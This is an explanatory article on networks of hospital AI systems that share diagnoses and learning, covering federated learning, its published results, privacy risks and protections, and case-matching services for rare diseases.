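# Networks of AI systems that share diagnoses and results: what they could achieve and what could go wrong

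## What a network of diagnosing AI systems is, and how much of it exists

A network of diagnosing AI systems is a set of AI programs in different hospitals and clinics that help work out what is wrong with patients and share what they find. Doctors have long shared their findings through letters, conferences and journals, which takes weeks or years. Programs could do it in seconds, for every patient. As of late 2026, hospitals have many of the parts, but judging by public accounts, very little of the network itself exists.

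In a hypothetical case, a hospital admits a woman who started a new blood-pressure drug ten days ago. She has a fever, a rash and a falling count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. Her doctors look for an infection, find none and stop all her medicines. She recovers, and they write "cause unknown" in her notes. The same week, a hospital 300 kilometres away admits a man on the same drug with the same three signs, but his doctors don't know about her case.

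Neither hospital has much evidence on its own. Suppose that each treats 1,000 people with the drug, and that one person in 100,000 would develop these signs in that period anyway. The chance of one such patient appearing at one hospital by coincidence is then about 1 in 100, and a hospital that uses hundreds of drugs will see coincidences of that size all the time. The chance of two among the combined 2,000 is about 1 in 5,000. This doesn't prove that the drug is responsible, because a network that compares thousands of drugs with thousands of symptoms will also find many 1-in-5,000 matches by chance, but it justifies looking further. A network with access to both records could show the match to the man's doctors while he is still ill, search other hospitals for a third patient, and suggest which of his medicines to stop first.

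### The basic terms

A model is a trained AI program. Its behaviour depends largely on its weights, the numbers set during training that hold what it has learned. An instance is one running copy of a model. If the two hospitals buy the same product, they may well run two instances with identical weights and therefore the same general knowledge of medicine, but the instances will have different patients. The information in the woman's notes stays with the instance that processed them unless somebody builds a channel to the other one.

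An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as databases and messages. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies and found that the medical literature uses the word loosely. It therefore classified systems by what they did, whatever their labels. It counted a program as an agent if it planned its steps, looked things up in the patient's record, called another program to measure a lesion and revised its answer, but not if it only took in a scan and put out a diagnosis.

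Latency is the delay between one system finding something and another being able to use it. Sending the message is usually the smallest part of that delay. If the woman's doctors write up her reaction only when she goes home, the latency is already several days before any computer is involved. If her record never leaves the building, the man's doctors will never receive it.

### What the systems can exchange

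Hospitals can share changes to a model's weights. Each hospital trains its copy of the model on its own patients, and the hospitals then combine the adjustments while the records stay where they are. This suits patterns that show up in thousands of patients. It would do little for the man with the rash, because two cases among many thousands would hardly change the weights, and no doctor could tell from the altered numbers that a woman in another city had reacted to the same drug. This method is also slow, since somebody has to run the training and ought to test the new version before anyone uses it on patients.

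Systems can also exchange a patient's record, a summary of it, or a finding such as "two patients on this drug have lost platelets". A doctor can read and check these, and a single case is enough to be useful. But both hospitals need to record the facts in compatible ways, and the details that make a case informative (age, dates, rare conditions) can also identify the patient.

Systems can also exchange opinions and requests. The second hospital's system might send the man's case to the first and get back "probably the drug", or ask it to search for similar patients. An opinion is short, and the hospital giving it doesn't have to share any records. But "probably the drug" could be based on fifty patients, one patient, or a guess, and the doctor receiving it can't tell which unless the system also sends its reasons.

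A real network would presumably mix all of these. But they fail in different ways, so it matters which one people mean when they claim that AI systems will "share what they know".

### Sharing and acting

Suppose the network has found the match. It could put a note on the screen of the man's doctor, or it could cancel the drug for him and every other patient who takes it at the connected hospitals. A network that only sends notes shares information, while one that also orders tests or changes treatment acts on that information, so a mistake does far more harm. If the match was a coincidence, the note would waste a few minutes of two doctors' time, but the cancellation would leave thousands of people without blood pressure treatment until someone noticed.

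The line between sharing information and changing treatment is less clear than this suggests. A network that only shares can still change treatment, because a doctor who reads the note may well stop the drug. In a middle arrangement, the system drafts and a person signs. Northwestern Medicine in Chicago introduced software in 2024 that analyses scans and writes the reports for a radiologist to check. Its chief of emergency radiology, Samir Abboud, could previously finish an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds; he told Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do* that a review now takes him about 45. He considers the human check necessary, but how much safety it adds depends on whether 45 seconds is long enough to catch errors in a well-written draft.

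An agent can also act without sharing information with other agents. For example, one that books appointments at one hospital never needs to exchange anything with an agent at another. Most of what hospitals have installed so far works this way.

### Where the idea comes from

The general idea is older than the technology. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) listed several routes to superhuman intelligence, one of which was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". His modest example of what a network could already do was Usenet, an early system of discussion boards. Its "group mind" helped the people who ran computers keep them going, and he thought the machines of the day would have collapsed under their own complexity without it. The two hospitals need something similar to Usenet, where strangers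 posted faults and fixes for one another.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence from collective superintelligence. According to EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, the first does what a human mind can do, but much faster. The second consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing thinking system and, according to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, does so across many very general domains. A network that only diagnosed patients would not qualify as a collective superintelligence however good it became, because diagnosis is a single domain. Still, the two hospitals would gain from a network mainly in the collective way, by combining what separate members have seen, and speed matters because it cuts the latency.

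*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, says the collective form is best at tasks that split into parts which can be done at the same time. Adding members or organising them better improves it, but communication between the parts adds overhead. The guide also suggests that a single fast system could do anything a comparable collective could, at least as well. In the drug case, this would be true only if the fast system could see both the man's record and the woman's, because reading his record a thousand times faster would not reveal her case. Getting access to records is a large part of the problem.

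One commenter in the discussion below the guide doubted that adding members helps much. The commenter argued that scientists already produce far more than their colleagues can read, so the number of recognised discoveries does not grow with the number of scientists. Others replied that the easy discoveries came first, and one of them knew of no evidence that could decide between the explanations. If attention is the limit, programs that process every report they receive would not face it, but the doctors who have to decide still would. In organism.earth's collection of quotes from the book, Bostrom notes that a society with more collective intelligence, as he defines it, is not necessarily better off or even wiser.

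The historian Yuval Noah Harari applied the idea to doctors in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), which Cruz (2019) quotes at length in the newspaper column *Doctors and drivers will lose jobs*. He thought a human doctor should be compared with an integrated network of AI doctors, which could all receive the same update at once, rather than with a single AI doctor. The network he described could run many rival algorithms, so a patient who disliked the answer from one company's AI doctor could ask another's.

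In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, explains that thousands of identical copies of a model can study different data and pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* quotes him at a conference in May 2023: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it."

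### What exists in late 2026

That sentence does not describe the copies that many hospitals now rent. In January 2026 OpenAI launched a set of healthcare products and began rolling out its chatbot at several large American organisations, including HCA Healthcare, Boston Children's Hospital and the University of California, San Francisco. The company said that each organisation keeps control of its patients' data and that it does not train its models on that data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI launches suite of AI tools for hospitals, health systems*. On those terms, the instance in Boston learns nothing from a patient in San Francisco. Hospitals would probably not sign up without such a promise, but it means that sharing a supplier and a model does not make them a network.

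AI use in general is common. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, cites an American Medical Association survey that puts adoption among physicians at 81%. Much of this use is for paperwork. Mint's report highlights note-taking, patients' phone calls and insurance claims among the tasks in which AI has broken through.

Agents follow the same pattern. In February 2026 executives of American health systems told Becker's Hospital Review that they had scaled agents mainly in administration. At Intermountain Health, which runs 33 hospitals, an agent had sorted more than 150,000 computer-support requests in five months and saved an estimated 20,000 staff hours. An executive at Northwestern Medicine said "we're still in the first inning" where patients' safety is at stake, and Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth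 in Arizona had gone a little further. It used agents for follow-up after discharge and for tests before surgery, but was not yet extending them beyond the departments that ran them. These are the executives' own accounts. They would probably be inclined to overstate their progress, so their caution about clinical work is more believable.

One exception closer to patient care is an agent at Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey that analyses trends in laboratory values and drafts recommendations for preventive care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Which AI companies health systems are betting on* (2026). It works within one health system.

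The newest deployments expand what agents can do more than what they can share. In November 2026 OpenAI extended its work on computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. In the company's example, a clinician recommends an MRI scan and the agent copies the information the insurer wants from the patient's record into the insurer's portal. Hospitals can decide which steps need a person's approval and keep a log of what the agent did, according to OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026). The partners include the insurer Cigna and the pharmacy and insurance group CVS Health. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) lists referrals and insurers' prior approvals among the uses. Such an agent acts across two organisations, but it only sends a form, and other hospitals' agents receive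 no information from it. In the same month Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, started a programme to find out how to bring agents into its workflows safely, according to ICT&health's *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI* (2026).

Something closer to a diagnostic network appeared in August 2026, when twelve American health systems formed the Diagnostic AI Consortium with Aidoc, a company that sells software for reading scans. The members care for nearly 20 million patients a year. They plan to design ways of working with diagnostic AI, measure the effects at their sites, and turn what works into practices that other hospitals can adopt. They will therefore pool evidence and governance rules, but the announcement, Aidoc (2026), describes no live exchange of diagnoses. The members expect their first results in 2027, at least four months after the consortium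 formed. Aidoc claims that its software runs in nearly 2,000 hospitals and analyses 60 million cases a year. If that is right, one supplier already reaches enough hospitals to make a large network technically conceivable, and what it still lacks is mostly permission to share, agreed formats and a reason for hospitals to trust what they receive.

China has gone further in spreading one hospital's model to many others. Doctors at East Hospital in Shanghai led the development of Med-Go, a language model that retrieves medical histories and offers suggestions in difficult cases. It now runs in 46 community health centres in the city's Pudong district and in more than 30 major hospitals elsewhere, according to *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily that relies on the hospital and the local government for its information. The hospital is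 also developing more than 40 agents for particular tasks. National guidelines call for widespread AI assistance in primary care by 2027 and near-universal coverage of grassroots clinics by 2030. This arrangement brings a leading hospital's expertise to clinics with fewer specialists. A network would also need the clinics to share their cases with the hospital and with each other, which the newspaper does not report.

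Some clinicians at East Hospital hesitated to use Med-Go because it took 20 to 40 seconds to respond, and its uptake in a department depended partly on whether the department head liked it. When Med-Go and a physician disagree, the physician decides. Duan Tao, who heads the hospital's centre for medical AI, expects that humans will eventually do less than 10% of the work in some workflows.

Research is ahead of practice, but by less than the number of publications suggests. Most of the 557 studies that Fan and colleagues collected tested their systems on public benchmarks, in simulations, on old records or with small groups of experts. Evidence from patients in routine care is scarce. Many of the studies describe "multi-agent" systems, which usually means several agents working on the same patient rather than a network of hospitals. Typically one agent reads the image, another checks the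 drugs and another writes the report.

Hospitals remain unconnected partly for technical reasons. Zhang Qi, an associate dean at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told China Daily that medical AI lacks unified data standards, and that different systems will need common interfaces and protocols to work together. She also said that hospitals hold large stores of valuable records but are reluctant to share them because of privacy and security concerns.

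## Sharing what each system has learned

Hinton's claim that every copy of a model knows whatever one of them learns is about copies sharing weights rather than sending messages. If this happened in hospitals, the system treating the man with the rash would already have learned from the woman's case, without anyone sending her record. The claim is roughly true inside the companies that train large models. It is harder to apply to hospitals, partly because most of their copies probably never learn from patients, and partly because one patient would hardly change the averaged weights.

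### Hinton's argument

The argument goes like this:

1. A digital model is separate from its hardware, so engineers can run exactly the same weights on thousands of machines.
2. Each copy can take in different data and calculate how its weights should change to absorb that data.
3. The copies can send one another these changes and all apply the average, which leaves them identical again.
4. Every copy then has something of what each of the others learned.
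5. This channel is far wider than language, so the copies pool knowledge much faster than people can.

People fail at step 1 because, as Hinton points out, when knowledge depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware, a successor can acquire it only by imitating the original's outputs, which is slow and painful. Hinton told an audience in Las Vegas that if people could average their weight changes, everyone in the room could take a different course and then they would all know everything (Buntz, 2024, *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*).

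AI systems can exchange information far faster than people can. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says a model with a trillion connections exchanges something like a trillion bits. A 500-word referral letter is about 24,000 bits as plain text, so a trillion bits would fill around 40 million letters. The summary of his 2025 lecture in University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* puts the advantage over people at "millions of times".

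But a trillion bits is the size of the message, not the amount learned. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) points out that weight changes can never contain more information than the data that produced them. If a hospital trained a trillion-weight model on only ten pages of the woman's notes, it would send an enormous file containing at most ten pages of information. Much of what copies exchange also seems unnecessary. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) reports that a model trained across 20 institutions performed about as well when the sites shared only the largest 25% of their weight changes.

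Averaging also requires models that started as copies of each other. Models with different architectures can't be meaningfully averaged, because their weights don't correspond, and even the same architecture is not enough. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 examples. The average of the two networks was far worse than either when they had started from different random weights, but clearly better than either when they had started from the same weights. So two hospitals that buy rival products can't pool what the products have learned in this way. One system would instead have to imitate the other's outputs, as a pupil imitates a teacher. If patients had the choice between competing AI doctors that Harari hoped for, the network would therefore lose some of the advantage Hinton describes.

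Finally, the argument only works if the copies keep learning. OpenAI has promised not to train on its hospital customers' data, so its models won't learn from those hospitals' patients in this way. Most other medical models in use are probably frozen too, since a supplier that changes the weights has to test the new version. A copy can use the woman's notes while working on her case, but doing so doesn't change its weights. Hinton's own example is chatbot training, where one company owns all the copies, gives them the same starting weights and chooses what each one processes. No one has that control in a network of hospitals.

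### Federated averaging

Federated learning, the usual name for pooling weight changes but not records, is an attempt to get the benefit of Hinton's averaging without that central control over data. McMahan and colleagues, who worked at Google, developed the standard method for mobile phones, whose owners' messages and photos were too private to upload. Each round has four steps:

1. A central server sends the current weights to the hospitals, or to a random selection of them.
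2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients, going through their records once or several times.
3. Each hospital sends back its new weights, or just the change.
4. The server averages the changes, giving each hospital influence in proportion to its number of patients, and starts the next round from the result.

For any one weight *w* the rule is

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + (n₁/n) × Δ₁ + (n₂/n) × Δ₂ + … + (n_K/n) × Δ_K

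where K is the number of hospitals taking part, Δ₁ is the change that hospital 1 proposes, n₁ is its number of patients, and n is the total number of patients.

If every hospital took a single training step per round, using all its records, the result would match one step of training on the pooled records. In practice, hospitals take many steps before they report back, because communication is slow. McMahan and colleagues found that taking more steps per round cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. But the hospitals' copies of the model drift apart between averages, and they drift further if the hospitals have different kinds of patients.

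Suppose three hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients, and propose changing one weight by +0.4, +0.1 and −0.1. The server calculates

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.6 × (−0.1) = 0.04 + 0.03 − 0.06 = +0.01

The small hospital proposed a change forty times as large. Its proposal had some effect, since the other two alone would have moved the weight by about −0.03, but almost nothing learned from its patients remains in the result. Hinton calls the averaging "very democratic" in the same interview, though in this version each patient gets a vote rather than each hospital. The small hospital will propose an increase again in later rounds, but training settles where the weighted proposals cancel out, and the largest hospital's proposal counts for 60% of the average.

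### When hospitals have different patients

Whether that is a problem depends on why the small hospital's estimate differs. A thousand patients give a noisier estimate than six thousand, so if +0.4 was mostly chance, shrinking it was correct. If the small hospital's patients are different, the shared model will be wrong for them, and more rounds won't fix that.

Unlike a single weight, a real model can adapt to differences between hospitals if its inputs show them. If the small hospital's patients are mostly over 80 and the model takes age as an input, it can learn one rule for the old and another for everyone else. The model may do badly when the inputs don't show the differences, such as another make of scanner or a local habit of ordering tests late. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* describes how brain imaging models struggle in hospitals whose scanners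 and populations differ from those in the training data.

Personalised variants of federated learning deal with this by letting the hospitals' models differ. In the simplest version, the hospitals train the shared model first, then each continues training it on its own patients, so the small hospital would move its weight back up towards +0.4. In another version, the hospitals share some layers of the network and each keeps its own version of the rest. *CITADEL*, a paper on the security of health records, cites evidence that personalisation improves predictions for institutions with unusual patients.

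Clustered variants group hospitals that propose similar changes and train one model per group. If the two smaller hospitals in the example formed a group, their shared weight would change by +0.175 and the large hospital's by −0.1. These changes are closer to what each hospital proposed, but each model learns from fewer patients.

Both approaches give up some of the benefits of federation. A small hospital that retrains on 1,000 patients may fit its model to chance patterns in their data, which joining the federation was supposed to prevent. Somebody also has to test each local version separately, because the copies are no longer identical and a finding about one may not apply to the others.

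### What federations have achieved

The COVID-19 study included 20 institutions on four continents. In 2020 their emergency departments needed to know which patients arriving with symptoms would soon need oxygen or a ventilator. The institutions trained a model called EXAM on 16,148 cases to predict this for 24 and 72 hours after arrival. The model used the patient's first chest X-ray and about 20 other values, such as age, blood tests and vital signs. Each site kept a fifth of its cases for testing and, for comparison, also trained a model on its own data alone.

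Dayan and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who went on to need a treatment above a random patient who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. For the 24-hour prediction, the local models averaged 0.795 on their own hospitals' patients, and EXAM averaged 0.920. On patients from all the sites, the local models' average fell to 0.667. The researchers then tested EXAM, without retraining it, at three hospitals that hadn't taken part in its training. At the largest, it correctly identified 95% of the patients who would be on a ventilator or dead within 24 hours and 88% of those who wouldn't.

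These gains are large, but there are reasons for caution. NVIDIA organised the study, which used its software. All three outside hospitals were in Massachusetts, as were several of the training sites. The study compared federated training with training at each site alone. Because nobody pooled the records, it could not measure what the sites lost by keeping their data apart. The training data recorded the oxygen patients received rather than what they needed, and early in the pandemic many doctors gave high-flow oxygen as a precaution. No regulator had approved the model when the paper came out.

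In EXAM, as in the worked example, a few sites held most of the data. The supplement to *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* lists the cases at each site, which range from 2,994 down to 24. The three largest sites had 53% of all cases and the smallest had 0.15%, so its patients can hardly have influenced the shared model. Yet sites with little data did much better with the shared model than with their own. One site had only two severe cases in its test data, and EXAM ranked them better than the local model did while raising fewer false alarms. A small hospital gains a lot from the network even though it contributes very little, provided its patients resemble those at the other hospitals.

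More recent evidence fits this. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, used records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federation raised the AUC by an average of 0.06 for a small neural network and 0.05 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but by only 0.002 for a simple logistic regression. The substantial, statistically significant gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. Larger hospitals, which have the most data to contribute, therefore have the least reason to join.

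Federation should help even large hospitals with rare diseases. Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, affects about 3 people in 100,000, and no single hospital sees enough patients to train a reliable model. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model across 71 sites on six continents, with 6,314 patients, to outline the tumour on MRI scans. Surgeons and radiotherapists need these outlines to plan treatment. The researchers started from a public model trained on 231 cases, and scored the overlap between each model's outline and an expert's from 0 to 1.

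On test cases from the participating hospitals, the final model improved on the public one by 33% for the tumour core, the part relevant to surgery. For the whole tumour, the paper reports a 16% improvement in its results section but 23% in its abstract. At hospitals outside the federation, the improvements were 27% for the tumour core and 16% for the whole tumour.

But 231 cases is a low starting point, and an intermediate model trained on 2,471 cases at 35 sites was already about as good as the final one, trained on 6,314. The difference on outside data was not statistically significant. Pati and colleagues note that the intermediate model was already within the range in which human experts disagree with each other, so there may have been little improvement left to make, or little that anyone could measure. They also trained a separate model at each of the four largest sites and combined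 the four models' answers. The federated model did not do significantly better than this combination. Federation let 71 hospitals cooperate without moving records, but four large hospitals that shared only their finished models would have achieved most of the improvement. Federation also made oversight harder, and the organisers found errors in the experts' outlines at one site only after training had ended.

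### Networks under construction

Four American cancer centres founded a network called the Cancer AI Alliance in October 2024: Fred Hutch in Seattle, Dana-Farber in Boston, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. It has $40 million in funding and seven technology partners, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK and the Cancer AI Alliance (CAIA)*. Its platform opened on 1 October 2025 with records of 1 million patients, stripped of names and other identifying details, according to TechTarget's *CAIA turns to federated learning, AI agents for cancer research*.

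One of its eight pilot projects is about cancer that has spread to the bones, which happens to up to half of patients with advanced disease. Early radiation can prevent fractures, but there are too many patients to treat them all, so doctors need to know who is at highest risk. Clemens Grassberger, who leads the project, is developing a model on Fred Hutch's data and will then send it to the other centres. Each will train it on about 70% of its patients' data and test it on the other 30% (Fred Hutch, 2026). He hoped to have a model running within months, but said he remained cautious because he had seen many approaches fail over 15 years.

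Another pilot studies a rare group of brain tumours. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025), the platform lets researchers compare, for the first time, how patients at several institutions fare on new targeted drugs for these tumours. In a demonstration in October 2025, researchers asked an AI agent in plain English to compare survival on two lung cancer drugs, and it drew the curve from all four centres' data within seconds. For a doctor with a specific question, this kind of shared analysis may be more useful than shared learning.

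The accounts from spring 2026 describe plans for trained models but no results. The Cancer Letter's *Cancer AI Alliance announces first wave of pilot projects* (2026) says the projects aim to show that such analysis is possible while patients' data stays private and local. A year and a half after its founding, the alliance had a working network but was still testing what it could do.

The US National Cancer Institute has a smaller network with a different design. In 2025 it tested the connections with three cancer centres. This year it is paying four centres to adapt MedGemma, Google's medical language model, to match cancer patients with clinical trials (National Cancer Institute, 2026). Each centre trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, without changing MedGemma's own weights, and the network combines only the adapters. The centres can all start from the same MedGemma, which meets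 Hinton's condition that everyone has the same model, but they send only a small fraction of the numbers they would send if they exchanged the full weights.

### How much reaches patients

Very little of the published research has been used in these networks, let alone in clinics. Ting (2024) reviewed 612 articles on federated learning in healthcare, published up to August 2023, and classed about 32 of them (5.2%) as real-life applications. A later review, *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, found that 13% of the studies it covered reported real-world clinical deployment. The two reviews covered different sets of studies and used different criteria, so the higher figure isn't good evidence of progress.

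Most of the other papers simulate a federation by dividing a dataset already held in one place among imaginary hospitals, then training a model as if the hospitals couldn't share data. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* counted 68 studies, of which six ran on a real distributed network and twelve tested their model on outside data. The record is somewhat better for heart disease. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* found that nine of 22 studies used real data from several sites and six tested the model at a site not used in training. These figures describe how realistic the experiments were and don't measure whether doctors use the models.

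Simulations are useful for comparing methods, and they have produced one encouraging result. Federated imaging models often reach 85–95% of the performance of models trained on pooled records, according to *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*. But simulations leave out legal hurdles, incompatible record systems and hospitals that go offline during training. *Recent methodological advances in federated learning for healthcare* also reviewed 89 papers proposing new methods and found systemic problems that compromised many of them.

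EXAM gives some idea of how long a real federation takes when the work is urgent. The organisers began recruiting institutions in March 2020, the sites prepared their data from June, and the model was public by the end of October. Seven months is fast for a study on four continents, but the man with the rash would need the answer the same week.

### What weight changes reveal

Weight changes can reveal patients' details even if the records never leave the hospital. Suppose a hospital trains a simple model for one step on a single patient. The model multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds a constant and turns the total into a risk. In training, the constant changes in proportion to the model's error, and each weight changes in proportion to the error times the patient's measurement. If the constant changes by 0.002 and the weight for age changes by 0.14, anyone who has both numbers can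 divide the second by the first to learn that the patient is 70. Dividing the other weight changes by 0.002 gives the patient's other measurements.

Hospitals normally train on many patients, and in a change based on thousands of them the details blur together. Patients' data is also harder to reconstruct from changes to a large network than from changes to this simple model. Still, McMahan and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the changes to some language models would show exactly which words a phone's owner had typed, and that attacks on larger networks were possible. Dayan and colleagues mention the risk that someone could reconstruct patients' images from the changes. Patients with rare conditions are especially exposed, because if only one patient has a certain disease, any change connected with it comes from her data.

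Secure aggregation hides each hospital's changes from the server. Every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its message and the other subtracts. In the worked example, the hospitals' weighted contributions were +0.04, +0.03 and −0.06. After adding and subtracting their secret numbers, they might send 7.04, 2.03 and −9.06. Each message is meaningless by itself, but the total is still +0.01 because the secret numbers cancel.

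The average is exact, so the model loses no accuracy. However, secure aggregation requires extra messages, becomes more complicated when a hospital drops out mid-round, and prevents the server from checking each hospital's contribution for errors or sabotage. It also doesn't protect anything that the total reveals. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own contribution from the total to find the other's. Homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add up numbers it can't decrypt, also preserves accuracy, but Dayan and colleagues warn that it may greatly increase message sizes and training time.

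Differential privacy protects against what the total reveals. The hospital or the server limits how much any one patient can affect the weight changes and then adds random noise. The method comes with a mathematical promise: whatever result an observer sees, it would have been almost as likely if any given patient's record had been missing. "Almost" means within a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number chosen in advance. With ε = 0.1 the probabilities differ by at most about 10%, while with ε = 3 they can differ by a factor of 20, which is not much of a promise. (Many versions also allow a small probability that the limit fails.)

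A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the model worse. Dayan and colleagues thought that hospitals would need a way to measure privacy before they could choose the least protection that is enough. In EXAM they tried sharing only the largest weight changes, and described this as one of several differential privacy techniques. This reduces what an eavesdropper receives, but without added noise it doesn't guarantee differential privacy, and the largest changes may well be the most revealing.

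Researchers often skip these protections. In the cancer imaging review, 53% of the studies relied only on keeping the records local, and 10% used differential privacy. Skipping them may be acceptable in a simulation on public data, but a live network would have to decide how much accuracy to give up, and rare findings would lose the most. A pattern found in 10,000 patients would still be easy to detect after the noise is added, but the woman's reaction to her blood pressure drug would not, because differential privacy makes the result look nearly the same whether or not she was ever a patient.

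## Sharing cases and findings, and what speed adds

Averaging weights loses the woman's reaction to her blood pressure drug, so a network meant to help the man with the rash has to share her case or a finding based on it. Somebody then has to tell real patterns from coincidences, and the network will contain more of both as more hospitals join.

### How many patients it takes

Suppose a drug causes a dangerous reaction in 1 patient in 100,000. If *n* people take it, the chance that none of them reacts is

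(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/100,000)

This falls to 5% when *n* is about 300,000, so a network needs about that many patients for a 95% chance of including at least one case. (As a rule of thumb, the number needed is 3 divided by the risk.) A trial of 3,000 people would have a 3% chance of including one. A hospital that gives the drug to 1,000 new patients a year would take 300 years to reach 300,000, while 300 such hospitals together would take one year.

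One case could be bad luck. For a 95% chance of seeing at least two, the network needs about 470,000 patients, and for at least three, about 630,000. Even then, the cases only point to the drug if people who don't take it rarely develop the same signs. Suppose they do so at a rate of 1 in 100,000, as in the original example, and the drug doubles the risk. Then 300,000 patients taking the drug would have six cases on average instead of three, but chance alone would produce six or more about one time in twelve, so the network needs many more patients to show that the drug is responsible than to detect the first cases.

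### False signals

Nobody knows in advance which drug to suspect, so the network has to test every drug against every symptom. With 100 drugs and 100 symptoms, there are 10,000 pairs. Medical researchers commonly test at the 5% level, which means accepting a result that chance would produce one time in 20. Even if none of the drugs causes any of the symptoms, about 500 pairs will pass the test.

Suppose 20 of the pairs are real and the test detects 16 of them. Doctors would get a list of about 515 signals, of which 3% are real.

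A stricter test shortens the list. If each pair must reach a level of 1 in 200,000 (5% divided by 10,000), only one scan in 20 will produce any false signal. But the match between the woman and the man, at about 1 in 5,000, would fail this test by a wide margin.

It would be better to use the lenient test to draw up the list and then repeat the test on patients from other hospitals. About 25 of the 499 false signals would pass again. If the test still detects 80% of real effects, 13 of the 16 real ones would also pass, so about a third of the remaining list would be real. This only works if the second group of patients is independent of the first. If a patient changes hospitals and both report her, the second report looks like independent confirmation of the first.

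### Finding a second patient

Doctors already share single cases in this way for rare genetic diseases. Everyone's DNA contains millions of variants, places where it differs from the usual sequence. A laboratory can often narrow these down to a few suspicious ones. If one is in a gene that nobody has linked to a disease, the doctors need to find an unrelated patient with similar symptoms and a variant in the same gene. According to *International Cooperation to Enable the Diagnosis of All Rare Genetic Diseases*, this search took roughly two to three years after researchers published the first case.

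Matchmaker Exchange, which launched in 2015, tries to shorten this search by linking eight databases. It works like this:

1. A doctor or researcher enters a suspected gene into one database, ideally with the patient's symptoms.
2. That database queries the others, which all keep their own data.
3. If somebody else has entered the same gene, the exchange puts the two in touch.
4. They compare their patients, usually by email, and decide whether the cases belong together.

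*Seven years since the launch of the Matchmaker Exchange* counts more than 120,000 cases and 13,520 genes, about 68% of all protein-coding genes.

Broad Institute's *Matchmaker Exchange* describes what this did for Cameron Coslov, a boy from New York whose parents had spent a decade looking for a diagnosis. His neurologist thought he had cerebral palsy. DNA sequencing in 2016 found variants in a gene called PI4KA, which doctors had not connected with any disease. His parents put his history and variants on a website, but nobody with a similar child replied. In early 2020 researchers entered his case into the exchange, and by April they had found Aurora Pujol, a geneticist in Spain who was studying nine other patients with variants in the same gene. His symptoms weren't quite the same as theirs, so the match was tentative until a week of tests at the US National Institutes of Health and laboratory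 work on his skin cells confirmed it.

The search took months at most, while the years before it were spent on wrong diagnoses and on getting his case into the system. An earlier search might have failed, though, because Pujol didn't start recruiting her patients until 2016.

Most matches don't lead to a collaboration. *Outcome of over 1500 matches through the Matchmaker Exchange* followed 194 suspected genes that a Canadian research programme, Care4Rare, submitted over two years. They produced 1,514 matches, about eight per gene, but only 15% of the genes led to a collaboration, which is still short of a diagnosis. For 82% of the matches, the researchers had to exchange emails to find out about symptoms or inheritance because the entry didn't include them. Many unproductive matches are to be expected in an exchange this large. It has 120,000 cases and 13,520 genes, or about nine cases per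 gene, so a new entry will usually match something even if its gene is harmless.

Matching patients by symptoms comes closer to what the two hospitals need, since nobody there has a suspect gene. *Phenotypic similarity-based approach for variant prioritization for unsolved rare disease* grouped undiagnosed European patients with similar recorded symptoms, then re-examined their DNA. It found variants that cause or probably cause disease in 8.8% of the 725 grouped patients. Researchers can also analyse all the patients' DNA together. *Joint, multifaceted genomic analysis enables diagnosis of diverse, ultra-rare monogenic presentations* did this for the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a group of American centres, and found new links between genes and diseases. It introduced new statistical methods because suitable ones for pooling patients with such rare diseases were still under development.

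### Looking again at old results

Sharing findings can help patients whose doctors stopped looking for a diagnosis years ago, because new knowledge can explain a DNA sequence already on file. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* cites a review of 29 studies in which reanalyzing the data, typically after about two years, gave 10% of undiagnosed patients a diagnosis.

The largest European attempt is Solve-RD, a consortium that pooled data from 37 institutes in 12 European countries and Canada. *Genomic reanalysis of a pan-European rare-disease resource yields new diagnoses* (Laurie, Steyaert and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,004 families whose earlier tests had found no cause. Software picked out suspicious variants from the stored sequences, and experts in genetics and the relevant diseases reviewed them. This produced diagnoses for 506 families (8.4%). Local teams that kept working on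 their own cases solved another 249 (4.1%).

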